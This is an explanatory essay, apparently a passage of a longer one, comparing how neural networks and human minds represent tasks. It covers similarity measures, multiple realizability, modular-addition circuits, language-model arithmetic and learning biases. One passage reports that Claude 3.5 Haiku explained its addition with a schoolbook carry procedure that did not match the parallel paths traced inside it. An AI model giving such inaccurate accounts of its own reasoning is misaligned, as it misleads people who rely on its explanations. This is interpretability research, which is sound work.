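# Why neural networks and human minds may represent the same task differently

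## What it means for two systems to share a representation

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Some now name the animal in a photograph about as well as people do, but they may organise the information behind their answers differently. Machine learning researchers, neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied whether they do. The answer affects what scientists can learn about brains by studying networks, and whether a human word such as "dog" describes anything inside a machine.

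A person and a network could give the same names to a thousand photographs and still represent them differently. The person might recognize an animal by its outline, and the network by the texture of its fur. The person might represent a wolf as similar to a dog, while the network represents it as most similar to other things that tend to appear in snow. The two may no longer agree when shown a line drawing or a photograph taken in fog.

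Here, a representation is the pattern of internal activity that a system produces for an input and uses in later processing. In a network, it is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. In a brain, it is the firing of a population of neurons, or as much of that firing as a scanner picks up. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) notes that philosophers of science also use the word for the way theories and models stand for physical phenomena. A concept is a representation that groups cases and that the system uses to sort, infer and act across many situations. A layer whose activity separates dogs from cats in one batch of photographs holds a representation, but whether it holds a concept of dog depends on what else the network can do with that representation.

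Two systems show a behavioural match when they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that the choice of inputs matters, since two networks may agree only because the inputs were easy. According to the survey, if two networks give different outputs, their activity must differ at some layer, unless the final step from activity to answer accounts for the whole difference. But identical outputs can come from quite different activity.

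In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any information-processing system: what it computes and why, what procedure and format it uses, and what physical hardware it runs on. In the animal task, the top level is the mapping from photographs to names, and the person and the network agree on it, at least for the thousand photographs tried. They differ at the bottom level, since one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Nobody in this debate expects otherwise, and many philosophers hold that different physical structures can implement the same mental kind, a thesis known as multiple realizability. The dispute is about the middle level, specifically whether the two systems pick out the same features of the picture and hold the results in the same arrangement.

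### Which differences to ignore

In the strict sense, no two systems have the same representation. If researchers train one network design twice from different random starting weights, unit 17 will end up with a different role each time. Almost everyone discounts that difference because the numbering of units is arbitrary, but researchers have to choose which other differences to discount.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) represents each system's activity as a table with one row for each input and one column for each unit. Two tables X and Y count as equivalent if X = YT for some transformation T from a chosen set. If the set contains only reorderings of the columns, the two systems must match unit for unit. If the set also includes rotations, information may be spread across units differently, but every distance and angle between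 inputs must stay the same. If the set includes every invertible linear map, one system's arrangement of inputs may also be a stretched or sheared version of the other's. One can also discard the coordinates and compare only the order of each input's neighbours, from nearest to farthest.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a measure of similarity between representations should ignore rotation and overall scale, but not other linear maps. There is a good argument for ignoring all linear maps. A network's next layer multiplies the activity it receives by a table of weights, so if the activity is multiplied by an invertible matrix and the weights by that matrix's inverse, the output does not change. Kornblith and colleagues accept this but give two reasons for a stricter measure. First, stretching the activity affects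 training, because gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights by which networks learn) makes faster progress along directions in which the data vary a lot. Networks trained from different starting weights also tend to agree about which directions those are, so a measure that ignores stretching discards something the networks have in common. Second, once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, a linear map can generally turn any arrangement of those inputs into any other, so a measure that ignores all linear maps would give every comparison a perfect score.

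In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that whether this is true depends on which differences one ignores. If one ignores every difference that a linear map can remove, convergence is nearly automatic on a small enough set of inputs. If one requires equal distances, networks of different widths, trained towards different goals, will generally fail the test. Existing tests fall between these two standards, close to ignoring only rotation and overall scale, but mostly because the available measures happen to work that way. Yao and colleagues add that two systems may arrange one collection of inputs alike and another differently, so anyone claiming that they share a representation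 must also specify the inputs.

### Four animals, two maps

For example, two systems might each represent a mouse, a horse, a minnow and a tuna with two units. In both systems, the first unit tracks whether the animal is a mammal or a fish, and the second tracks its size. System A places the mouse at (0, 0), the horse at (0, 1), the minnow at (4, 0) and the tuna at (4, 1). System B places the mouse at (0, 0), the horse at (0, 4), the minnow at (1, 0) and the tuna at (1, 4).

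Both systems correctly sort all four animals into mammals and fish, so their behaviour matches perfectly on this task and these animals. System A classifies an animal as a fish if its first number exceeds 2, and system B does so if the first number exceeds 0.5. However, the distances between the animals differ between the two systems.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| mouse–horse | 1 | 4 |
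| mouse–minnow | 4 | 1 |
| mouse–tuna | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| horse–minnow | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| horse–tuna | 4 | 1 |
| minnow–tuna | 1 | 4 |

The mouse's nearest neighbour is another mammal, the horse, in system A and another small animal, the minnow, in system B. All four animals change nearest neighbours in this way, so the overlap between the two sets of nearest neighbours is zero. Yet a very simple linear map, which divides the first number by 4 and multiplies the second by 4, turns A into B exactly. The two systems therefore share a representation if we disregard differences that a linear map can remove, but have nothing in common if we compare nearest neighbours.

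The difference could affect behaviour as soon as the task changes. If each system is taught a new word for the mouse and extends it to the nearest other animal in its representation, system A will apply the word to the horse and system B to the minnow.

### Four ways to put a number on it

A system's representational geometry is the pattern of distances or similarities among its representations. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems' representations agree on a stated measure, and is unrelated to alignment in the sense of shared values. Researchers mostly use four measures, and each gives a different result for the two maps above.

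**Linear predictivity** is the most forgiving of them here. One fits a linear map from one system's activity to the other's and asks how much of the variation the fit accounts for. With X and Y as the two activity tables, each column shifted to an average of zero, the formula in Kornblith and colleagues is

R² = 1 − min ‖X − YW‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries and the minimum runs over all possible weight tables W. Systems A and B score a perfect 1 in both directions. The score need not be symmetric, though, as Williams and colleagues stress. Imagine a system C that has only the mammal-or-fish unit. System B predicts C perfectly, but C accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation in B, because nearly all of that variation has to do with size. When researchers report that a network predicts brain activity, the reverse prediction might look much worse.

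**Representational similarity analysis** (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where the difficulty was that no one could match units at all. *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential early application in which Kriegeskorte and coworkers showed pictures of objects to people and monkeys. They recorded the people with a brain scanner and the monkeys with electrodes in single neurons. A scanner's volume element has no counterpart among a monkey's neurons, but "how different are the responses to these two pictures?" has an answer in both species. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, lay out the procedure, one computes a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli, does the same for the second system, and correlates the two lists:

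RSA = ρ(a, b)

Here a and b are the two lists of pairwise dissimilarities, and ρ is usually a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Researchers use the order because a scanner may distort the distances themselves. For systems A and B, ordinary distances and Spearman's rank correlation give 0.5. The result is that high because mouse–tuna and horse–minnow are the two pairs farthest apart in both systems. Kendall's tau-a, which Nili and colleagues prefer when a model predicts tied values, gives 0.27 on the same data.

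**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) also compares whole tables of pairwise similarities, but it uses inner products in place of distances and keeps their sizes. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

with X and Y centred as before. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a helpful picture of it: treat each system's similarity table as one long arrow, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It runs from 0 to 1. Systems A and B get 32/257, or about 0.12, since the mammal–fish contrast dominates A's table and size dominates B's.

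**The mutual nearest-neighbour score** is the one Huh and colleagues relied on. For each item i, find its k nearest neighbours in each system, count how many appear in both sets, divide by k, and average over all n items:

score = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

N(i) and M(i) are the two neighbour sets. With k = 1, systems A and B score 0, as computed above. With k = 2 they score 1, because the mouse's two nearest neighbours are the horse and the minnow in both systems, and their order doesn't affect the score. The swing is extreme because there are only four animals, but it shows why a score is hard to interpret without knowing k. The formula also varies. One version in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues divides by the number of distinct items across both sets, so two sets of ten neighbours with five in common score a third instead of a half.

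Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend towards agreement between networks. They defend switching to another measure by arguing that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it counts the similarity of every pair of items, even pairs such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose distance may not matter. That argument is reasonable for testing whether two systems group similar items together. It is less reasonable for comparing their overall layout, such as whether all living things lie on one side and all artefacts on the other, because two systems can form the same small clusters but arrange them differently. The measures also have statistical faults that can raise or lower a score regardless of how similar the systems are.

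### Getting a comparable table from people

Researchers can read a network's activity directly but can measure a person's only with a noisy scanner, so many studies start from behaviour. They can use judgements of dissimilarity, reaction times or the rate at which people confuse two objects. In the popular odd-one-out task, a participant sees three pictures, such as a mouse, a horse and a minnow, and picks the one that fits least with the others. Picking the minnow counts as a vote that the mouse and horse belong together. The similarity of two objects is the share of trials containing both in which participants picked the third object. The third picture provides a context for the comparison, and participants don't have to rate similarity on a seven-point scale.

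A thousand objects can form more than 166 million trios, so researchers collect answers for a sample of them and fit a model to predict the rest. They can give a network the same test by finding the two pictures in each trio that produce the most similar activity patterns and counting the third as the network's choice. Systems A and B would disagree on all four trios that can be formed from their animals.

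Tables of human judgements also partly match brain recordings. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* uses RSA to compare people's similarity judgements with brain scans and with magnetic recordings from outside the skull. The correspondence was strongest in ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas, and it appeared as early as 80 to 100 milliseconds after a picture was shown.

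People's answers differ from one person to another and from one day to the next, which limits how well any system can predict them. If 60 people in 100 choose the minnow, 30 the horse and 10 the mouse, a system that always gives the same answer to that trio can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The noise ceiling is the best score possible given the noise in the data. For RSA, Nili and colleagues define it as the correlation that the unknown true model would be expected to reach.

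No one has the true model, so researchers estimate the ceiling from above and below. For the upper estimate, they average all the participants' dissimilarity tables and correlate that average with each person's table. This comes out too high because the average includes that person's noise. For the lower estimate, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's, and the result is a little low because the data are limited.

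A model with a correlation of 0.3 is therefore missing most of what the data could reveal if the ceiling is 0.9, but has accounted for nearly everything measurable if the ceiling is 0.35. Even in the latter case, the model may still differ from people in ways the experiment was too noisy to detect. Nili and colleagues advise improving the experiment when a model reaches a low ceiling.

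## Why one behaviour can have many internal solutions

Philosophers argued for multiple realizability, the view that different physical structures can produce the same kind of mental state, long before anyone could inspect a trained network. In the 1950s and 1960s, some materialists held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, so that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres. In "Psychological Predicates" (1967), Hilary Putnam replied that mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different nervous systems, yet all of them can apparently feel pain. If pain were a single kind of physical state, every animal in pain would have to be in that state, which Putnam thought very unlikely. He proposed that a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects, which many kinds of structure could share.

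In the 1970s Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science other than physics. An economic law about money covers coins, banknotes and signed cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically, so no law of physics could replace it. Fodor thought the same was true of psychological laws.

These arguments mostly concern hardware. In 1988 Putnam extended them to challenge his own earlier view, arguing that one mental state can also correspond to different computational states. That claim bears on the middle of Marr's three levels.

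In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object that many supposed cases of multiple realization involve things that differ only in irrelevant detail. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one pull corks in the same way, and the metal matters only because it is rigid. In a genuine case, two things do the same job but differ in the features that let them do it, as a spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap do. Whether other cases count depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. Shapiro once counted a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew as two different realizations because their levers work differently, while the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini counts them as one mechanism because both screw into the cork and pull.

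In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected on empirical grounds that neuroscientists routinely apply findings from one species to another, which would hardly work if the same mental function had unrelated structures behind it. Sungsu Kim replied that related species may share brain structures only because they inherited them. A real test needs systems that acquired the same ability independently. Trained networks nearly meet this condition, though engineers have borrowed some design ideas from brains.

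### Two ways to add on a dial

Modular addition is addition on a dial. On a 12-hour dial, 7 + 8 = 3 because the count starts again after 12. The task is simple enough for researchers to work out how a network performs it.

Suppose a system represents each hour as a point on a circle, 30° apart, with 12 at 0°, 7 at 210° and 8 at 240°. The "clock" method adds the two angles. The total is 450°, which is 90° after a full turn, and 90° is the position of 3. But a network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and to add angles it has to multiply coordinates:

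cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The attention mechanism in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, can do this because it lets activity from one input scale the activity from another.

The "pizza" method averages the two points. The average of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225°, slightly inside the rim. Every pair of hours that adds up to 3, as 7 and 8 do on a clock, has its average on the line through the centre from 45° to 225°. Pairs that add up to 4 have theirs on a line 15° further round. The twelve lines divide the dial into slices, so a system can find the sum by working out which slice the average is in.

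| Pair | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: direction of the average | Pizza: length of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 8 | 90° | 225° | 0.97 |
| 6 + 9 | 90° | 225° | 0.71 |
| 5 + 10 | 90° | 225° | 0.26 |
| 4 + 11 | 90° | 45° | 0.26 |
| 3 + 12 | 90° | 45° | 0.71 |
| 1 + 2 | 90° | 45° | 0.97 |

One way to get the answer from the line is to double the angle of its direction. Twice 225° is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, and twice 45° is also 90°, so both ends of the line give the answer 3. A network can approximate this doubling without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

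The length of the average depends on how far apart the two hours are. For hours a and b it is

length = |cos(15° × (a − b))|

When two hours are six apart, their average is at the centre of the dial, so its length is zero. The pizza method therefore can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 on this circle, although the sums are 8 and 10. The clock method works equally well for every pair because it adds the angles.

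In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this difference to tell the two methods apart in trained networks. They worked with a dial of 59 numbers and compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. A network gives each possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest score. The correct answer's score should depend on the gap between the two inputs under the pizza method but not under the clock method. They grouped the input pairs by gap, measured the spread of the correct answers' scores within each group, and divided the average of these spreads by the spread over all pairs. The result is near 0 if the gap almost fixes the score and near 1 if the gap is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard transformer.

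Each network used several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, so a pair far apart on one circle could be close together on another. When all but one circle was removed from the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed when the two numbers were certain distances apart, as the pizza method predicts. The pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in this one-circle network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

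Both networks added perfectly before this intervention. A dial of 59 has only 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check every one, which no one can do with photographs of animals. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention on the same task and data, and found a sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the team left the question of how those networks work for later study.

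### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that these networks had learned different methods. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets one split a sum into smaller sums. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can work out 7 + 8 modulo 12 from the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing 7 and 8 by 3 leaves 1 and 2, which add up to 3, or 0 modulo 3. Dividing them by 4 leaves 3 and 0, which add up to 3. The answer is 3, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4.

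Because 59 is prime, the networks can't split the problem by its factors and must use a looser method. According to McCracken and colleagues, each unit responds to a band of answers that are neighbours on one of the network's circles. Each band contains many wrong answers, but different circles put different numbers side by side, so only the right answer gets strong support on all of them. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size. The team found this pattern in transformers with and without working attention, and in simpler networks with no attention mechanism.

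In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' published networks, one "clock" and one "pizza", and examined groups of units together. In both networks, the first layer after attention arranged the pairs of inputs in the same flat disc, the shape that comes from averaging two points on a circle. They found the same similarity in hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

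They did find a different arrangement in a network that receives the two numbers side by side, without combining them first. Its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one direction for the first number and the other for the second. They count this as the same family of solution because a linear map flattens the torus into the disc. But the torus can't be recovered from the disc, because the disc has a single point for both 7 + 8 and 8 + 7, while the torus has a separate point for each. As with linear predictivity, whether the two networks match depends on which one the researcher starts from.

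The two replies share most of their authors. Describing clock and pizza as one abstract algorithm may be the most useful description, but at a sufficiently abstract level any two systems that add correctly are doing the same thing. The finding about the disc is a stronger objection because it concerns the same networks that were used as evidence for two methods, so the original example is now weak evidence that training produces unrelated procedures.

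The networks still differ in which circles they use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that this depends on a network's random initial weights. For a 12-hour clock, one network might place successive hours 30° apart and another 150° apart. Adding angles gives 3 for 7 + 8 on both circles. But the neighbours of 7 are 6 and 8 on the first circle and 12 and 2 on the second, so a nearest-neighbour comparison would find no overlap. By Polger and Shapiro's test, the networks look more like two versions of one mechanism than two different mechanisms.

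### How language models add

Small networks trained on a single sum might be unusual, so researchers have also studied addition in language models, which learn it as a by-product of predicting text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The researchers looked for "features", which are patterns of activity they can label by what activates them, and traced how some features activate others.

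"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. In the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other path, which deals only with the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

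When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. The fuller account in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human explanations in its training data, and that training separately shaped how it does them.

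The researchers also tested part of this account by changing the model's internal features. The last-digit feature for 6 and 9 appeared in unexpected places, such as academic citations where the model had to work out a year from a journal's founding date and volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as the account implies. But Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it reveals may be artefacts of the tools.

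The comparison with people is also limited, because the researchers compared the model with a written procedure and did not measure how people add in their heads. Someone adding 36 and 59 might well start from 36 + 60, and many people, like the model, have memorized the sums of single digits. Still, the case shows that a correct answer with a familiar human explanation is poor evidence of the procedure that produced it.

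Other teams describe addition in language models differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them with the clock method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, using questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle, which would suggest moving six steps round.

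Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activity between prompts. When they copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The circle of months reappeared at the point where the model gives its answer, but only several layers after the addition. The addition itself involves other circles, which track remainders. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers worked on the study, explains that the model works out 6 + 8 separately for each circle, getting 0 on a circle of 2, 4 on a circle of 5 and 4 on a circle of 10.

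A researcher who had found only the circle of months could easily have concluded that the model adds like a clock. Similar geometry in two systems therefore does not establish that they use the same procedure. These three accounts also do not show that language models add in three different ways, because each team chose its own models and used its own methods, and some of the variety may come from the methods.

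### What the order of lessons leaves behind

In the dial experiments, the networks differed in design or in their starting weights. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, kept both the same and varied only the order of training. Two copies of a small image network started with identical weights and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence, for up to 10,000 weight updates.

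Mutlu repeated this with 20 pairs of networks and counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached that standard. Mutlu then compared the networks in each matched pair at two of their layers using CKA, the measure that compares whole tables of pairwise similarities. The score is

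history score = 1 − (CKA at layer one + CKA at layer two) / 2

where "layer one" and "layer two" are the two chosen layers. A score of 0 would mean that the two networks' similarity tables agreed perfectly, up to overall scale. The average was 0.139, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.127 to 0.153, which corresponds to an average CKA of about 0.86.

A follow-up with five pairs continued the shared training to 50,000 updates. The average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end. Five pairs are too few to show that the gap was growing, but it was clearly not closing. The effect also did not depend on teaching different digits first. In another five pairs, each network learned all ten digits from the start. One network saw them upright and then turned by 90°, and the other saw them in the reverse order. The matched pairs averaged 0.162.

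But both networks in a pair had learned much the same information. After 10,000 shared updates, Mutlu froze the networks and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from internal activity, to identify the digit. The probes' average accuracy differed between the two training orders by only 0.09 percentage points with 500 labelled examples of each digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. The arrangement of the information seems to have affected how many examples a new classifier needed, much as the two maps of four animals would lead to different guesses about a new word.

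The paper's title overstates how similarly the networks behaved, since the matched networks gave different answers to 3.06 per cent of the images. Two networks can be equally accurate but make their mistakes on different images, so equal accuracy does not guarantee the same behaviour. Some of the internal differences between the networks may cause those different answers.

It is also hard to say whether 0.139 is a lot, because Mutlu does not report the score for two networks that had the same lessons in the same order but began with different random weights. If such pairs also scored about 0.14, the order of lessons would matter no more than ordinary variation between training runs. The experiment is decent evidence that training history can have a lasting effect, but it used one small network and one easy dataset, so it gives little indication of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

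### From "many solutions exist" to "a different one will be found"

One could argue from these cases that, because the human internal arrangement is only one of many that produce the same behaviour, a trained network will almost certainly end up with a different one.

Many different internal solutions can produce the same behaviour. In one sense this is trivial, because any linear change to one layer that the next layer undoes gives an equivalent network, and there are infinitely many such changes. But the agreement that Kornblith and colleagues describe between separately trained networks suggests that training reaches only a small part of the space of solutions, and we can't tell which part from the size of that space.

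In *Counting Arguments and AI*, a blog post mainly about predictions of AI catastrophe, Gyges compares this kind of reasoning to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids, note that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. But evolution doesn't draw sequences at random. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so it was fairly easy to get one by modifying the other, however many useless sequences there are. Similarly, the number of possible solutions matters only if a search is roughly equally likely to end at any of them.

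Here the missing ingredient is inductive bias, whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Let p(s) be the chance that a network ends up with solution s, and q(s) the chance that a human mind does. If the two learn independently, then

chance of a match = Σ p(s) q(s)

where the sum runs over all the solutions. Suppose there are only three. If the network is equally likely to reach each one, the chance of a match is one in three. If the network and the human both reach the first solution 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. If the network favours the first solution that strongly and the human favours the second, it falls to about 9 per cent, well below what a random draw would give.

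The reply to the counting argument removes a bad reason for expecting networks and people to differ, but it doesn't show that they will match, because a strong bias can make difference more likely as well as less. The dial experiments show how bias affects which solution a network learns. McCracken and colleagues point out that a network could in principle add with a single circle, but that training rarely produces such a network, because the right answer would score only slightly higher than the wrong ones. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, though, networks with quite different attention mechanisms share a bias towards the same disc.

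The chance of a match also depends on what counts as one solution. If every network that uses circles counts as the same solution, very few differences may remain. But if the order of the numbers on each circle matters, two copies of the same design may fail to match. Some researchers also argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which would tend to make a match more likely.

The case for difference is stronger if it relies on learners' biases towards particular solutions rather than on the number of possible solutions. A change in attention altered how Zhong and colleagues' networks scored their answers, even if it did not give them a new algorithm, and a change in the order of lessons left a measurable trace in Mutlu's networks. People differ from networks in their wiring, in what they learn first and in how they learn it. It would be surprising if such large differences together had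 no effect on which solution each reaches. However, the evidence so far comes from comparing small networks with one another and does not measure the brain's biases.

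## How evolution and gradient descent shape what gets represented

Evolution supplies many of the biases that people bring to learning, while a network's biases come from its design, its data and gradient descent. Both evolution and gradient descent improve a system through many small changes, without anyone needing to specify what the system should represent. But evolution makes those changes to genes, while gradient descent makes them to the network's weights.

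Natural selection changes brains by changing the genomes that build them. Suppose a mutation slightly alters how a mouse's visual system develops, so that the mouse runs for cover when a dark shape grows quickly overhead. If mice with the mutation escape more hawks, they leave more offspring and the mutation becomes more common. Each mouse also learns during its life, for instance where the nearest burrow is, but its offspring don't inherit that knowledge.

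Gradient descent changes the network's weights. Training usually starts with random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss turns its errors into a single number. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out how much the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

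new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope for a weight is the change in the loss per unit of change in that weight. If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.002. Gradient descent updates every other weight the same way, then repeats the process on the next batch.

Gradient descent can adjust a useful internal feature directly by changing individual connections. Evolution can reach the same feature only through genes that influence how the brain grows and learns, and those genes often affect many of the animal's other traits.

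### Objective, data and body

Evolution and gradient descent also reward different things. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, sums up an animal's problems as the "four Fs": feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. Evolution therefore favours distinguishing between things that call for different responses, such as food and poison. A network that learns to label photographs benefits from representing anything that helps predict the label. If most photographs of wolves contain snow, representing snow lowers the loss, but representing how dangerous a wolf is lowers it only if that helps predict the label. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which favours representing whatever affects that text, from a writer's spelling habits to a character's plans.

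During a lifetime, though, the brain learns from surprises and from rewards such as food and company, not from how many descendants a person has. Evolution shaped what counts as a reward, so its influence on an adult's concepts is mostly indirect.

Children and neural networks also learn from different data. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that learned from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get as many answers. Most of what children see comes without a label, so they have to rely on regularities in the scene, such as the way a dog's legs and head move together. That should favour representing the dog as one object that continues to exist when it walks behind a sofa. Separate photographs contain much less of this information, and training on text favours the distinctions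 that people put into words.

Animals also have bodies, and what they do changes what they see next. In rats, neurons called place cells fire when the animal is in a particular location. Zador notes that this kind of map appears the first time young rats explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate. But the rat has to learn the contents of each map, and it forms a new one when it enters a new environment. A network that only names photographs doesn't have to navigate, and nothing in its training favours a map centred on its own position. This difference depends on the task, since such a map could lower the loss for networks trained to steer robots or play games.

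### Wiring a brain from a short genome

Firing neurons use energy, and long connections take up space. These demands should favour representations that need few active neurons and short connections. Standard neural network training doesn't penalise highly active units or long connections unless developers add a penalty. It is hard to tell from this argument alone how much these demands affect particular human concepts, but researchers can simulate the consequences of the genome's limited size.

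*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares how much information a genome can hold with how much it would take to list every connection in the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect to which needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and listing its connections might take at least 10¹⁵ bits, over 100,000 times more than the human genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" or "connect to cells with a certain marker on their surface".

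Zador calls this compression of innate abilities into the genome the "genomic bottleneck", and argues that it limits how complicated the wiring rules can be. Even so, many specific behaviours are innate. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and when mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives another example, newly hatched turtles heading for the sea.

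Human concepts probably combine innate structure and learning. Newborn babies can tell faces apart, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first encounter them. But people and monkeys learn to recognize particular faces. According to Zador, the innate circuits provide a scaffold for this learning.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested what a bottleneck does to a network. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, and a much smaller "genomic" network, with about 2,000 parameters, to generate those weights. Each unit in the large network had a binary code, and the small network used the codes of two units to compute the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small network to its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the cycle.

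The final rebuilt network recognized 94 per cent of new digits before any further training. An ordinary network started at 10 per cent, which is chance, and reached about 98 per cent after training. With a smaller genomic network, which compressed the weights 1,038-fold, the rebuilt network still started at 79 per cent.

Compression also seemed to change the larger network's features. The main ones looked like templates for individual digits without compression, and more like Gabor filters with it. Gabor filters are striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle, as many neurons in the early visual cortex do. The change suggests that a bottleneck can favour general-purpose features over specialized ones, although the only evidence is how the features looked in one small network.

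These features did not make the network better at learning new things in general. A network that started from the digit "genome" learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Transfer worked better from a nine-layer network trained on colour photographs. Copying its first two layers in compressed form helped a new network learn to read house numbers more than copying the uncompressed layers did, though copying the last two layers did not help. A bottleneck may therefore be most useful for early processing, where many tasks need the same features.

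### Changing only the learning rule

Neuroscientists don't know exactly which rule the brain uses to change its connections. *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) tested whether the choice of rule affects what a network represents when the task stays the same. The networks learned to link eight living things (oak, pine, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) to their properties, from a list of 15 that included having roots and being able to fly. Each item had its own input unit, so a network could come to represent an oak and a pine as similar only because of the properties they share.

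The researchers varied two numbers. One of them, γ, sets how strongly the network's output feeds back into its hidden layer, the layer between input and output:

hidden activity = W₁x + γW₂ᵀŷ

Here x is the input, ŷ is the network's current answer, and W₁ and W₂ are its two tables of weights. The other number, η, sets the amount of Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, whether or not the answer is right. A negative η weakens those connections instead. Every rule also included a correction for errors.

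| Rule | γ | η | What the hidden layer emphasizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | close to 0 | 0 | the full hierarchy, from animals and plants down to single species |
| Contrastive Hebbian | 1 | 0 | fine distinctions, such as oak and pine |
| Quasi-predictive coding | −1 | 0 | broad distinctions, such as animals and plants |
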